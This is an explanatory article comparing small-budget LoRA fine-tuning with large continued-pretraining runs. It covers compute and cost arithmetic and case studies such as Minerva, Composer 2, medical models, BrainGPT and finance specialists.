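# Large-scale and small-budget fine-tuning of language models: what each can add and what it cannot teach

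## How do small and large fine-tuning differ?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. A hobbyist might fine-tune a chatbot on a few hundred sample conversations so that it writes in a certain tone, while a company might fine-tune a model on tens of billions of words of mathematics or computer code. The mechanism is much the same, but the amount of text can differ by a factor of a hundred thousand or more. Researchers disagree about what each kind of fine-tuning adds to a model.

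A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers (matrices), whose entries are the model's weights, or parameters. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more likely.

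Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of general text. Continued pretraining, the usual form of large-scale fine-tuning, uses the same task on text from one domain, usually for billions of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, and full fine-tuning updates all of its weights.

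In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) applied two of these procedures to the same base model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code for continued pretraining and 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers for supervised fine-tuning.

### LoRA adapters

Most people who fine-tune on a small budget leave the base model's weights alone and train a small addition to them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For each weight matrix W that the trainer chooses to adapt, the method substitutes

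W′ = W + (α/r)BA

In models of about seven billion parameters, a weight matrix W commonly has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Its 16,777,216 weights stay frozen throughout training. The trainer adds two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Before adding them, the trainer multiplies BA by α/r, where the constant α sets how heavily the addition counts. Dividing by r keeps the best size of training step roughly the same at every rank, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools.

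Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model at the first step. Only A and B change during training. At rank 16, each has 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072 trainable parameters, equal to 0.78 percent of the number of weights in W.

However long training runs, the adapter can change W in at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096. This limit starts to hurt performance once the training data contain more information than the adapter can store.

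An adapter is small even when it covers the whole model. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. The count grows in proportion to rank, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million, roughly half a percent of the model. Couch (2026) points out in *You probably don't want to fine-tune* that such a file takes up tens of megabytes. Anyone who already has the base model needs to download only the adapter. A server can also keep one copy of the base model in memory and switch between many adapters.

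### Tokens, operations and dollars

The most common uses of fine-tuning involve 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, roughly the range from a long magazine article to a novel, according to *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025). Public instruction sets, which are shared collections of prompts and answers, are about a thousand times larger. Biderman and colleagues used the 73-million-token programming set and a 103-million-token mathematics set. Further training on a whole domain takes tens of billions of tokens. Google's largest Minerva mathematics model had 26 billion tokens of further training, and the two smaller ones had more than 100 billion each, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). Recent small open models had 2 to 36 trillion tokens of pretraining, according to *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026).

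A standard rule converts these figures into computing work:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations each weight requires per token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication-and-addition when the model makes its prediction, then in two more, one to carry the error signal back to earlier layers and one to work out how the weight should change. Each multiplication-and-addition counts as two operations. The rule leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, so it slightly underestimates the total for long documents.

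The table applies the rule to a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over its data, at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That rate is about 40 percent of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely rented data-centre chip (GPU).

| Kind of run | Distinct tokens | Operations for one pass | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning in common use | 10,000–100,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ – 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1–10 seconds |
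| Public instruction set | about 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3 hours |
| Domain run | 20–40 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁰ – 1.7 × 10²¹ | 580–1,170 hours |
| Pretraining | 2–36 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² – 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 58,000–1,050,000 hours |

In practice, models train on small data sets in many passes. Zhao and colleagues used 40 passes in their first experiments. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 40 passes over 100,000 tokens add up to 4 million training tokens and take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or seven minutes on the H100. A single pass over 20 billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations and 580 GPU-hours, or three days on eight GPUs.

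An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the small run costs about 35 cents and the large one, on 20 billion tokens, about $1,700. An individual may well pay more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October, and Couch assumes about $5 for a machine that is always available. At $5, the large run would still cost less than $3,000.

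These costs are for a run that goes smoothly at a good speed, and real runs can be much slower. Ganesan, working alone, trained a 500-million-parameter model from scratch on 40 billion tokens in about 13 hours on eight H100s. That is 104 GPU-hours, or roughly $300 at the November price. Only 169 million of the model's parameters are active for any one token, so by the rule of six each GPU performed about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, little more than a quarter of the rate in the table. Small models tend to keep a GPU less busy than large ones, so a 7-billion-parameter model should come closer to the table's rate. At Ganesan's rate, the 20-billion-token run would cost about $6,400.

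The cost of one run also excludes failed attempts, data gathering and checking results. Couch estimates that a LoRA run on an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000 examples costs a few dollars, but warns that his figures could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. He argues that engineering and later hosting cost far more than the training.

LoRA itself does little to reduce the compute needed for training. The base model still has to make predictions and pass the error signal back through every layer, and LoRA skips only the step of calculating changes to the frozen weights. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, and its formula gives 67 percent for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16. Small fine-tuning takes little compute mainly because it uses so little text.

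The cost of training rises in proportion to model size as well as the amount of text. Training the largest Minerva model, which has 540 billion parameters, on 26 billion tokens required about 8.4 × 10²² operations, as much as pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. On rented H100s, that would take about 58,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $170,000. These estimates are reasonably consistent with the experience of von Csefalvay (2025), a practitioner who has worked at several scales. *Post-training* divides the field into single-GPU work at tens to hundreds of dollars a run, company clusters at thousands, and the leading laboratories at millions.

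### Memory

LoRA makes a larger difference to memory. In the usual set-up for full fine-tuning, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction and size of the change that training calls for), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer uses to compute each update. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes. An H100 has 80, so the job takes at least two.

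With LoRA, the frozen weights need only two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes in total. An adapter of 40 million parameters, at the full 16 bytes each, adds about 0.6 gigabytes. This fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, with room for the intermediate results that training also has to hold. Full fine-tuning has to hold them too, which is one reason the saving in practice can be smaller than the ratio of 16 bytes to 2. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, *LoRA* reports a threefold cut in memory, although the number of trainable parameters fell by a factor of 10,000.

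The largest models are too big for a hobbyist to fine-tune, even with an adapter. At two bytes per parameter, a 540-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which requires 14 H100s before any training starts. Full fine-tuning would require more than a hundred H100s.

Some individuals can now afford a large run, though, if the model has only a few billion parameters. Someone with $2,000 or $3,000 can rent eight GPUs for three days and train a 7-billion-parameter model on as many tokens of Python as Biderman and colleagues used. They may not have enough text, however. Public collections of that size exist for code and mathematics (OpenWebMath alone has 14.7 billion tokens), but a company's manuals or the literature of a small discipline would be far smaller. Text generated by another model can make up part of the shortfall, but Couch warns that it covers a much narrower range of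 cases than real life does. Small and large fine-tuning therefore often differ more in the amount of data and the size of the model than in price. It makes sense to define them by tokens, with thousands to a few million for a small run, often with an adapter, and billions for a large one. The public instruction sets fall in between.

Pretraining a model from scratch is still too expensive on a small budget. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take about a million GPU-hours, or some $3 million. When Ganesan and colleagues compared their own models with others of up to about a billion parameters, the ranking followed the number of pretraining tokens more closely than the number of parameters. Every model that beat their 500-million-parameter one was pretrained on at least 300 billion tokens. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model benefits from its pretraining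 without paying for it.

### Teaching or eliciting

That inheritance makes it hard to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a model, by adding knowledge or abilities it lacked, or only elicits what it already had. A model trained on trillions of tokens has already met a great deal of medicine, law and programming. If it answers medical questions better after fine-tuning on medical text, it may have acquired new medical knowledge, or it may only have learned to give the knowledge it already had in the form that scores well on the test.

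A model can score higher after fine-tuning because it has learned something new or because it makes better use of what it had already learned, and the scores from two programming runs on Llama 2 are consistent with both. Biderman and colleagues tested both versions of the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The model solved at best 26 percent of them after training on 20 billion tokens of raw Python, and 50 percent after supervised fine-tuning on 73 million tokens of questions and answers, with eight passes over the data. They had expected the smaller set to give the better result, because its questions and answers resemble the test problems more closely than ordinary code does. These examples may only have shown Llama 2 what an answer should look like, so that it could use skill it already had. They may also have taught it new skill, since GPT-4, a much stronger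 model, had helped to write them, and a worked solution may well teach more per token than an average page of code.

What the training is supposed to add also matters. A fact is a piece of information that a model cannot work out from other things it knows. One fact that Zhao and colleagues tried to teach was that a heat index of 53 °C was recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024. A skill is a procedure that carries over to cases outside the training data, such as solving a new algebra problem. Style is the manner of an answer, such as its tone or layout. Researchers can test for a fact by asking the model for it, but they have to test for a skill with new problems, because the model may have memorized the old ones.

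The three also differ in how much information they involve. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one tone of writing amounts to about five bits, or five yes-or-no answers, whereas their other experiment, on Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, required the model to learn hundreds of separate facts. The data set limits how much any method can learn from it. By the rule of thumb in Thinking Machines' study, a model memorizing text learns at most about one bit per token, so it can learn at most about 12 kilobytes of new information from 100,000 tokens and 2.5 gigabytes from 20 billion. Twelve kilobytes is more than enough for a tone and enough for many facts, but it is very little for a whole field of knowledge, though a useful skill can take little information to describe.

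Zhao and colleagues dispute a rule that practitioners often draw from these differences, which is to fine-tune for style and supply facts some other way. They call the division between style and facts "a distinction without a difference". They point out that writing in British English is writing as if one were British. That is close to writing as an athlete who competes for England, and this in turn is close to writing as if England had won the World Cup, which amounts to having learned a fact. They think success depends on more concrete factors, such as how much there is to learn and whether the training text has the same form as the later questions. They base this on about 4,000 experiments, all on small data sets, and they expect qualitatively different trends once the data approach the size of continued pretraining, so evidence from one scale may be a poor guide to the other.

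## What has training on tens of billions of tokens added?

For its Minerva project in 2022, Google continued pretraining three general-purpose PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on mathematical and scientific text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports each model's test scores before and after, which show in some detail what a large run can add. The comparison is still useful, although Minerva's scores no longer indicate how well AI does mathematics, since AI systems have now proved theorems that had been open for decades.

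### The training text

The new text came to 38.5 billion tokens. About 21 billion came from 1.2 million papers on arXiv, a public server where scientists post their work, and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. PaLM's pretraining had included neither collection. During fine-tuning, papers and web pages each supplied 47.5 percent of the tokens, and general text from PaLM's pretraining supplied the other 5 percent. Trainers often mix in old text to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as a model learns from new text.

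Google took particular care to keep the formulas. Mathematicians type them in LaTeX, a markup language in which `\frac{a}{b}` means a divided by b. Many web pages store this code inside scripts or tags, which ordinary text cleaning deletes along with the menus and advertisements. Google's software searched for pages with mathematical markup and kept the LaTeX (or a similar plain-text notation) in place among the words. About 80 percent of the pages had formulas in one of these forms. Most of the others used MathML, a different format, and Google discarded them.

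Keeping the formulas in the training text matters because each line of algebra in a worked solution follows from the one before, so a model can't predict the next line well without learning some algebra. The study credits the preserved notation for Minerva's success at calculation and manipulating symbols. That is plausible, but Google reported no run on the same pages with the formulas removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

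The smallest model trained on 164 billion tokens of this mixture, or about four and a half passes over the web pages and nearly four over the papers. The middle one trained on 109 billion, or about three passes over the web pages and two and a half over the papers. The largest trained on 26 billion, less than one pass over either collection, and the study calls it "highly undertrained" compared with the others. Any difference between the models may therefore come from the number of parameters, the amount of text, or both.

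### Scores before and after

Answering a mathematical question takes several abilities at once. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the project, list reading a mixture of ordinary language and notation, and recalling the relevant formulas, among others. Google used four tests that call on these abilities in different proportions:

- MATH has about 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems, many of them hard, with the questions in LaTeX.
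- GSM8k has simpler word problems in everyday English.
- MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
- OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems, which Google's contractors adapted from course materials published by MIT.

Each prompt began with a few example questions and answers. On all but the multiple-choice test, the model then wrote out a solution, and a program checked only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in a single attempt.

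| Test | Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| | 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 23.2 |
| | 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| GSM8k | 8 billion | 4.1 | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| | 62 billion | 33.0 | 52.4 | 19.4 |
| | 540 billion | 56.5 | 58.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-STEM | 8 billion | 22.0 | 35.6 | 13.6 |
| | 62 billion | 39.1 | 53.9 | 14.8 |
| | 540 billion | 58.7 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
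| OCWCourses | 8 billion | 1.5 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| | 62 billion | 5.9 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| | 540 billion | 7.1 | 17.6 | 10.5 |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, 14.1 percent to 8.8, with about one sixty-third as many parameters. For this kind of problem, training on mathematical text helped more than making a general model much larger. On GSM8k, the largest PaLM scored far higher than the smallest Minerva, 56.5 percent to 16.2.

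Google trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains. Google's researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH questions and estimated that 8 percent of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30 percent at the hardest level. Reducing the model's score of 27.6 by 8 percent would still leave it above 25, compared with PaLM's 4.4.

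### Why the largest model gained little on word problems

The 2.3-point gain on GSM8k is unusually small, and the study does not explain why. Short training can't be the whole reason, because the same 26 billion tokens raised the model's MATH score by 24.8 points. The model also had room to improve on GSM8k, where more than 40 percent of its answers were still wrong.

A more likely reason is that the largest PaLM had already learned most of what it could from mathematical text about such problems. In a typical word problem, a baker might sell 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the model has to find the total. The hard part is following the story and choosing the right sums. A model can get plenty of practice at following stories from general text, and PaLM's score on GSM8k rose from 4.1 to 56.5 percent as the model grew, without any special training in mathematics.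 Research papers contain few stories of this kind. On MATH, where the questions are full of notation, PaLM improved much less with size and had far more to gain from Google's new text.

The other results fit this explanation. The two smaller models began with lower GSM8k scores and gained 12.1 and 19.4 points. On MMLU-STEM, too, the largest model began with the highest score and gained the least. But the smaller models had also trained on four to six times as many tokens, which may account for part of the difference. Google would have had to train the largest model on a similar number of tokens to separate the two explanations.

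### Gains from voting

Minerva's best-known scores are higher than those in the table because they use majority voting. Google had each model attempt every MATH problem many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer. The two smaller models made 256 attempts per problem and the largest made 64. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct ones agree.

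Voting raised the three MATH scores to 25.4, 43.4 and 50.3 percent. These gains come from extra computing at test time, since voting doesn't change the model's weights. With one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 24.8 points higher than PaLM. Comparing Minerva's 50.3 percent with voting to PaLM's 8.8 percent without it would overstate the gain from training as 41.5 points.

GSM8k allows a fair comparison because both models' scores use voting over 40 attempts per question. The largest PaLM scored 74.4 percent and the largest Minerva scored 78.5 percent. Voting added roughly 18 to 20 points to either model's score, and the mathematical training added about four.

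On the undergraduate problems, the largest Minerva model answered 17.6 percent correctly on a single attempt and 30.8 percent with voting. The abstract of the final conference paper reports that Minerva can answer "nearly a third" of them, which matches the voting result. The abstract in the conference's online listing for *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* has "nearly a quarter" instead, which is close to the 62-billion-parameter model's 23.5 percent with voting. The results table in the final paper supports the higher figure for the largest model.

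### Skill or recall

The millions of pages of mathematics used to train a model might include the test questions. Google checked for this in three ways, all with the 62-billion-parameter model.

First, the researchers took 100 MATH problems that the model had answered correctly and on which its attempts agreed most, since these seemed most likely to have been memorized. A program compared them with the mathematical web pages in the training set, and the researchers read the 250 closest matches but found none of the 100 problems. Some MATH problems do appear on the web, so Google's collection evidently did not include those pages. The search left out the research papers in the training set, but high-school exercises are much less likely to appear there.

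Minerva's developers rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing the wording of some and the numbers in others. A model that had memorized the answers should do worse once the numbers change. Minerva's accuracy varied from problem to problem but was not clearly higher on the originals. Twenty problems are enough to reveal widespread memorization, but such a small test could easily miss a small effect.

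The last check compared Minerva's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test questions, at least one correct attempt closely matched the official wording, and these solutions tended to be short. Minerva often reached the right answer by a different route, and its score with voting barely changed when the researchers discarded the attempts that most resembled official solutions.

Together these checks make it unlikely that the gains came from memorized test answers. The researchers did find that Minerva relied heavily on remembered facts, such as the values of square roots and trigonometric identities, which it combined into new solutions. But missing facts were a minor cause of failure. In 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the 8-billion-parameter model did not, the smaller model's main error was faulty reasoning in 82 and faulty calculation in 70.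 It used an incorrect fact in only 16.

These results don't settle whether PaLM already had some of the skill, because a model can often solve more problems than it does in a single attempt. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6 percent on MATH with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts it reached the correct final answer at least once on 84.5 percent of problems. Google estimates that this figure would still be above 68 percent if correct answers reached through bad reasoning were excluded. PaLM may also have been able to solve many more problems than its 4.4 percent score suggests, but the study gives no comparable figure for it. Some of Minerva's gain could therefore be greater reliability on problems that PaLM would have solved occasionally.

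### A small fine-tune on the same test

Google also tried to raise the MATH score with far less data. It fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM and Minerva on MATH's own training set, which has more than 7,000 problems with worked solutions, perhaps two million tokens in all. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* gives the results in an appendix, for three versions that differed in the examples placed in the prompt.

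| Fine-tuning on MATH problems | PaLM 8B, percent correct | Minerva 8B, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| With four fixed examples in the prompt | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| With four random examples in the prompt | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| With no examples in the prompt | 5.6 | 13.0 |

This compares the two budgets on one model and one test. Each small run lasted up to 3,000 steps, with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. It therefore trained on at most 786 million tokens, repeating the same few thousand problems. By the rule of six, and at the H100 speed and price used earlier, a run of that length would take about 28 GPU-hours and cost about $80. Minerva's 164 billion tokens would take about 5,900 GPU-hours and cost about $17,000. The large run used roughly 200 times as much computing and added 12.6 points to PaLM's score, compared with 4.1 for the best small run.

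The small run helped a lot for its size, but it closed only about a third of the gap. If PaLM had lacked only the habit of setting out a solution in the expected form, thousands of worked solutions should have closed most of it. The large run therefore seems to have added something that the small one could neither draw out nor teach. The small runs' scores may even be slightly too high, because Google chose which version of each model to keep by its score on the test itself.

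Minerva gained nothing from the small run despite that advantage. Its score fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points, too small a change to mean much when each figure comes from a single run. The researchers concluded that supervised fine-tuning becomes less useful as the earlier training text gets better and more varied. Their results fit that conclusion, but they tested it at only one model size and with one set of problems. The MATH solutions were also short and written for people, and longer or more carefully chosen solutions might have improved either model more.

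### Composer 2

Not every large domain-specific training run has helped as much as Minerva's, but companies still build products this way. A recent example is Composer 2, a programming agent that the software company Cursor released in March 2026. It reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web to complete a task. Cursor's coding tool has since become Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

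Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Cursor left this out of its launch announcement, and a developer then spotted the Kimi name in Cursor's software. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirmed the arrangement and described Cursor's contribution as continued pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on a large amount of compute.

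Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the continued pretraining in three parts. Most of the compute went to training on text that was mostly code, in sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter part used sequences of up to about 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with long stretches of code. The last part was a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

Cursor has not disclosed how many tokens it used. The only public clue is a remark by its vice president Lee Robinson, reported in Particle News' *cursor confirms composer 2 built on moonshots kimi k25 after community discovery*, that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as it took to train the base model. But Robinson's figure combines continued pretraining with reinforcement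 learning, so it can't be used to calculate the number of tokens. The newer Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi model, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining among the undisclosed details.

Cursor published some evidence that the first stage helped the second. It measured the model's loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token, on its own private code, which the base model should not have seen. Throughout continued pretraining, the loss fell by about the same amount each time the training doubled.

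Cursor tested whether a lower loss leads to a better agent in a separate experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a coding model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, then gave each the same kind of brief supervised fine-tuning and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush summarizes the finding as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent".

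Three copies of one model, about a thirty-fifth the size of Composer 2, are limited evidence for the word "reliably." Cursor also compared the rewards after a fixed number of steps, so the copies with more pretraining might have learned faster without ending up better. Cursor did not choose its own base model on loss alone. It chose Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi's total loss on Cursor's private code was about 18 percent higher than that of DeepSeek V3.2, another open model. Kimi did much better on questions about programming libraries (83.2 percent against 68.9) and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

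Composer 2 clearly outscored its base model, Kimi K2.5, on two of the three tests that Cursor reported. On CursorBench, which uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent. On Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7 percent. On the third test, SWE-bench Multilingual, models fix reported bugs in public software. Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up but 73.0 in Moonshot's.

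The last two figures show how much a score can depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Cursor trained Composer 2 inside a close copy of its own product and then tested it there. Some of the improvement, especially on CursorBench, may come from familiarity with those tools. The rest could come from new programming knowledge or better use of the knowledge Kimi already had.

The published scores also don't show how much of Composer 2's gain came from continued pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning, because Cursor gives no benchmark results for Kimi after either stage alone. The Qwen experiment suggests that more continued pretraining is better than less, but it doesn't measure how much that stage contributed to Composer 2. Cursor expected reinforcement learning to matter a great deal, and it ignored agent tests when choosing a base model because this stage can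 change agent abilities so drastically. During reinforcement learning, the model improved both on average and in the best of several attempts. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was finding new solutions, although researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach new abilities.

Even if Cursor published separate runs for continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results might not show how much each stage contributed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a good solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and the model may need knowledge from continued pretraining to do so. In that case, part of the gain would depend on having both stages.

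## When does a large domain run add little?

Minerva gained a great deal from training on mathematical text, but other models have gained little or nothing from training on a single field. Sometimes the base model had already been trained on most of the field's public text, or a newer general model soon did better than the specialist. A domain run can also add less than it could have because the model sees the text only after general pretraining has finished.

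### Medical models and their base models

Medicine is a good field in which to check for gains because many medical models and their base models are public. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models. The two models in each pair had the same design and number of parameters and differed only in the medical training. Most of that training text came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

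The models answered 13 sets of medical questions, most of them exam-style, after seeing three solved examples. The medical model did significantly better than its base in 12.1 percent of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2 percent. The rest showed no significant difference. The models' developers had typically reported improvements, and prompts explain much of the disagreement with these results.

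A model's score depends on both its knowledge and how well the prompt suits it. Given an unfamiliar layout, a model may repeat all the answer choices instead of picking one, and the scoring program counts that as a wrong answer. Using the medical model's best prompt for the base model too therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage. Jeong and colleagues instead searched up to 110 combinations of layout and solved examples for each model, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of questions.

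An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, shows how much the choice of prompt can matter. When Clinical-Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2 both used the prompts that worked best for Clinical-Camel, the medical model won on 54.5 percent of the question sets and lost on none. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on 36.4 percent. For one set of clinical questions, the two prompts differed mainly in their solved examples and in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

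A model can also appear to improve by chance, since some of the tests have only about a hundred questions. Jeong and colleagues resampled each test 10,000 times to see whether a lead was larger than chance would explain. In the original study, without solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4 percent of comparisons under the strict rules. They won 70.5 percent when the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead as a win.

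The extended version added three medical models and a set of tasks based on hospital notes. It also used LoRA adapters to fine-tune both models in each pair on each task's training questions, to test whether medical training had at least made a model better at learning the tasks.

| Test | Medical model wins | No clear difference | Base model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
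| Hospital notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Hospital notes, after fine-tuning on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

After fine-tuning, the medical models had an average advantage of only 1.6 percentage points on the knowledge questions. One of them, BioMedGPT-LM, did worse than its base model on 92.3 percent of the knowledge sets when prompted, but better on 75 percent after fine-tuning. Its medical training had apparently added some useful knowledge while damaging its ability to answer in the required form, so the prompted scores alone understate the training's benefit.

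Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already read much of the medical text. Public pretraining collections often include PubMed articles, so training on them again would teach little. This is an inference, because Meta has not published a full list of Llama's training text. It fits the finding that, after fine-tuning, medical models based on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those based on the older Llama 2. But those models also had different medical training, so the newer base may not be the reason.

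Google's more recent MedGemma models have done better against their base, Gemma 3. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ranked 61 models by how often each beat the others on medical benchmarks. On tasks with checkable answers, medical training raised the win rate of the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.321 to 0.378 and that of the 27-billion-parameter model from 0.461 to 0.502. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) found that the smaller model gained 6.8 points, to 53.3 percent. Neither study tuned the prompt for each model, so some of the gain may come from the layout of the questions, though Warner and colleagues reduced that problem by accepting correct answers in unexpected formats. Together, the comparisons suggest that medical training can help, but that many earlier medical models had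 gained much less than their developers thought.

### A small gain in neuroscience

For BrainGPT, which had a much narrower purpose, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens from 100 neuroscience journals, as described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. The adapter was unusually large, with 629 million weights, about 8 percent as many as the model. One pass over this text would cost at most about $110 at the H100 speed and price used earlier.

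The test, BrainBench, had 200 pairs of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. One abstract in each pair was genuine, and the other described the same experiment with a different result. The researchers counted a model's answer as correct if it gave the genuine abstract a higher average probability per token. General models averaged 81.4 percent without special training, compared with 63.4 percent for human experts.

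The neuroscience training improved Mistral's score by 3 percent, or five or six more correct answers. Memorization is unlikely to explain the gain, because the training articles ended in 2022 and the test abstracts dated from 2023.

BrainGPT's gain on BrainBench was small, even though the test suited its training unusually well. The model was trained to predict neuroscience articles, and BrainBench measured how well it predicted neuroscience abstracts. It did not have to follow instructions or choose a letter, so it avoided the problem that hurt BioMedGPT-LM. Training made the model assign much higher probability to genuine abstracts, but text in a familiar style becomes more probable whether or not its results are true. The score could rise only if training changed the gap in probability between the genuine and altered versions of an abstract.

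### General models that overtake specialists

A specialist model can improve on its base model and still be a poor investment if a better general model comes out soon afterwards. The best-known case is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. Its text collection contained 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion of general text. Bloomberg wanted to test whether "high-quality finance-specific data will yield better results on financial tasks" (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). The model trained on 569 billion tokens. By the rule of six, that would take about 120,000 H100-hours and cost about $350,000 at the November 2026 price.

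*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) credits BloombergGPT with significantly better results on financial tasks than earlier models. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that BloombergGPT appeared. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions about company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43 percent correctly, while GPT-4 scored between 69 and 76 percent without being shown any solved examples, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). The comparison shows that general progress helped more on this task than hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text, but not that the financial text was useless, since GPT-4 differed in many other ways.

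Models specialized for finance still have trouble keeping up with general models. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and asked models to find them. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model finds.

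| Model | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General, base of the two specialists | 9.85 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance specialist | 3.19 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | Finance specialist | 15.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning | Newer general model | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | Newer general model | 39.99 |

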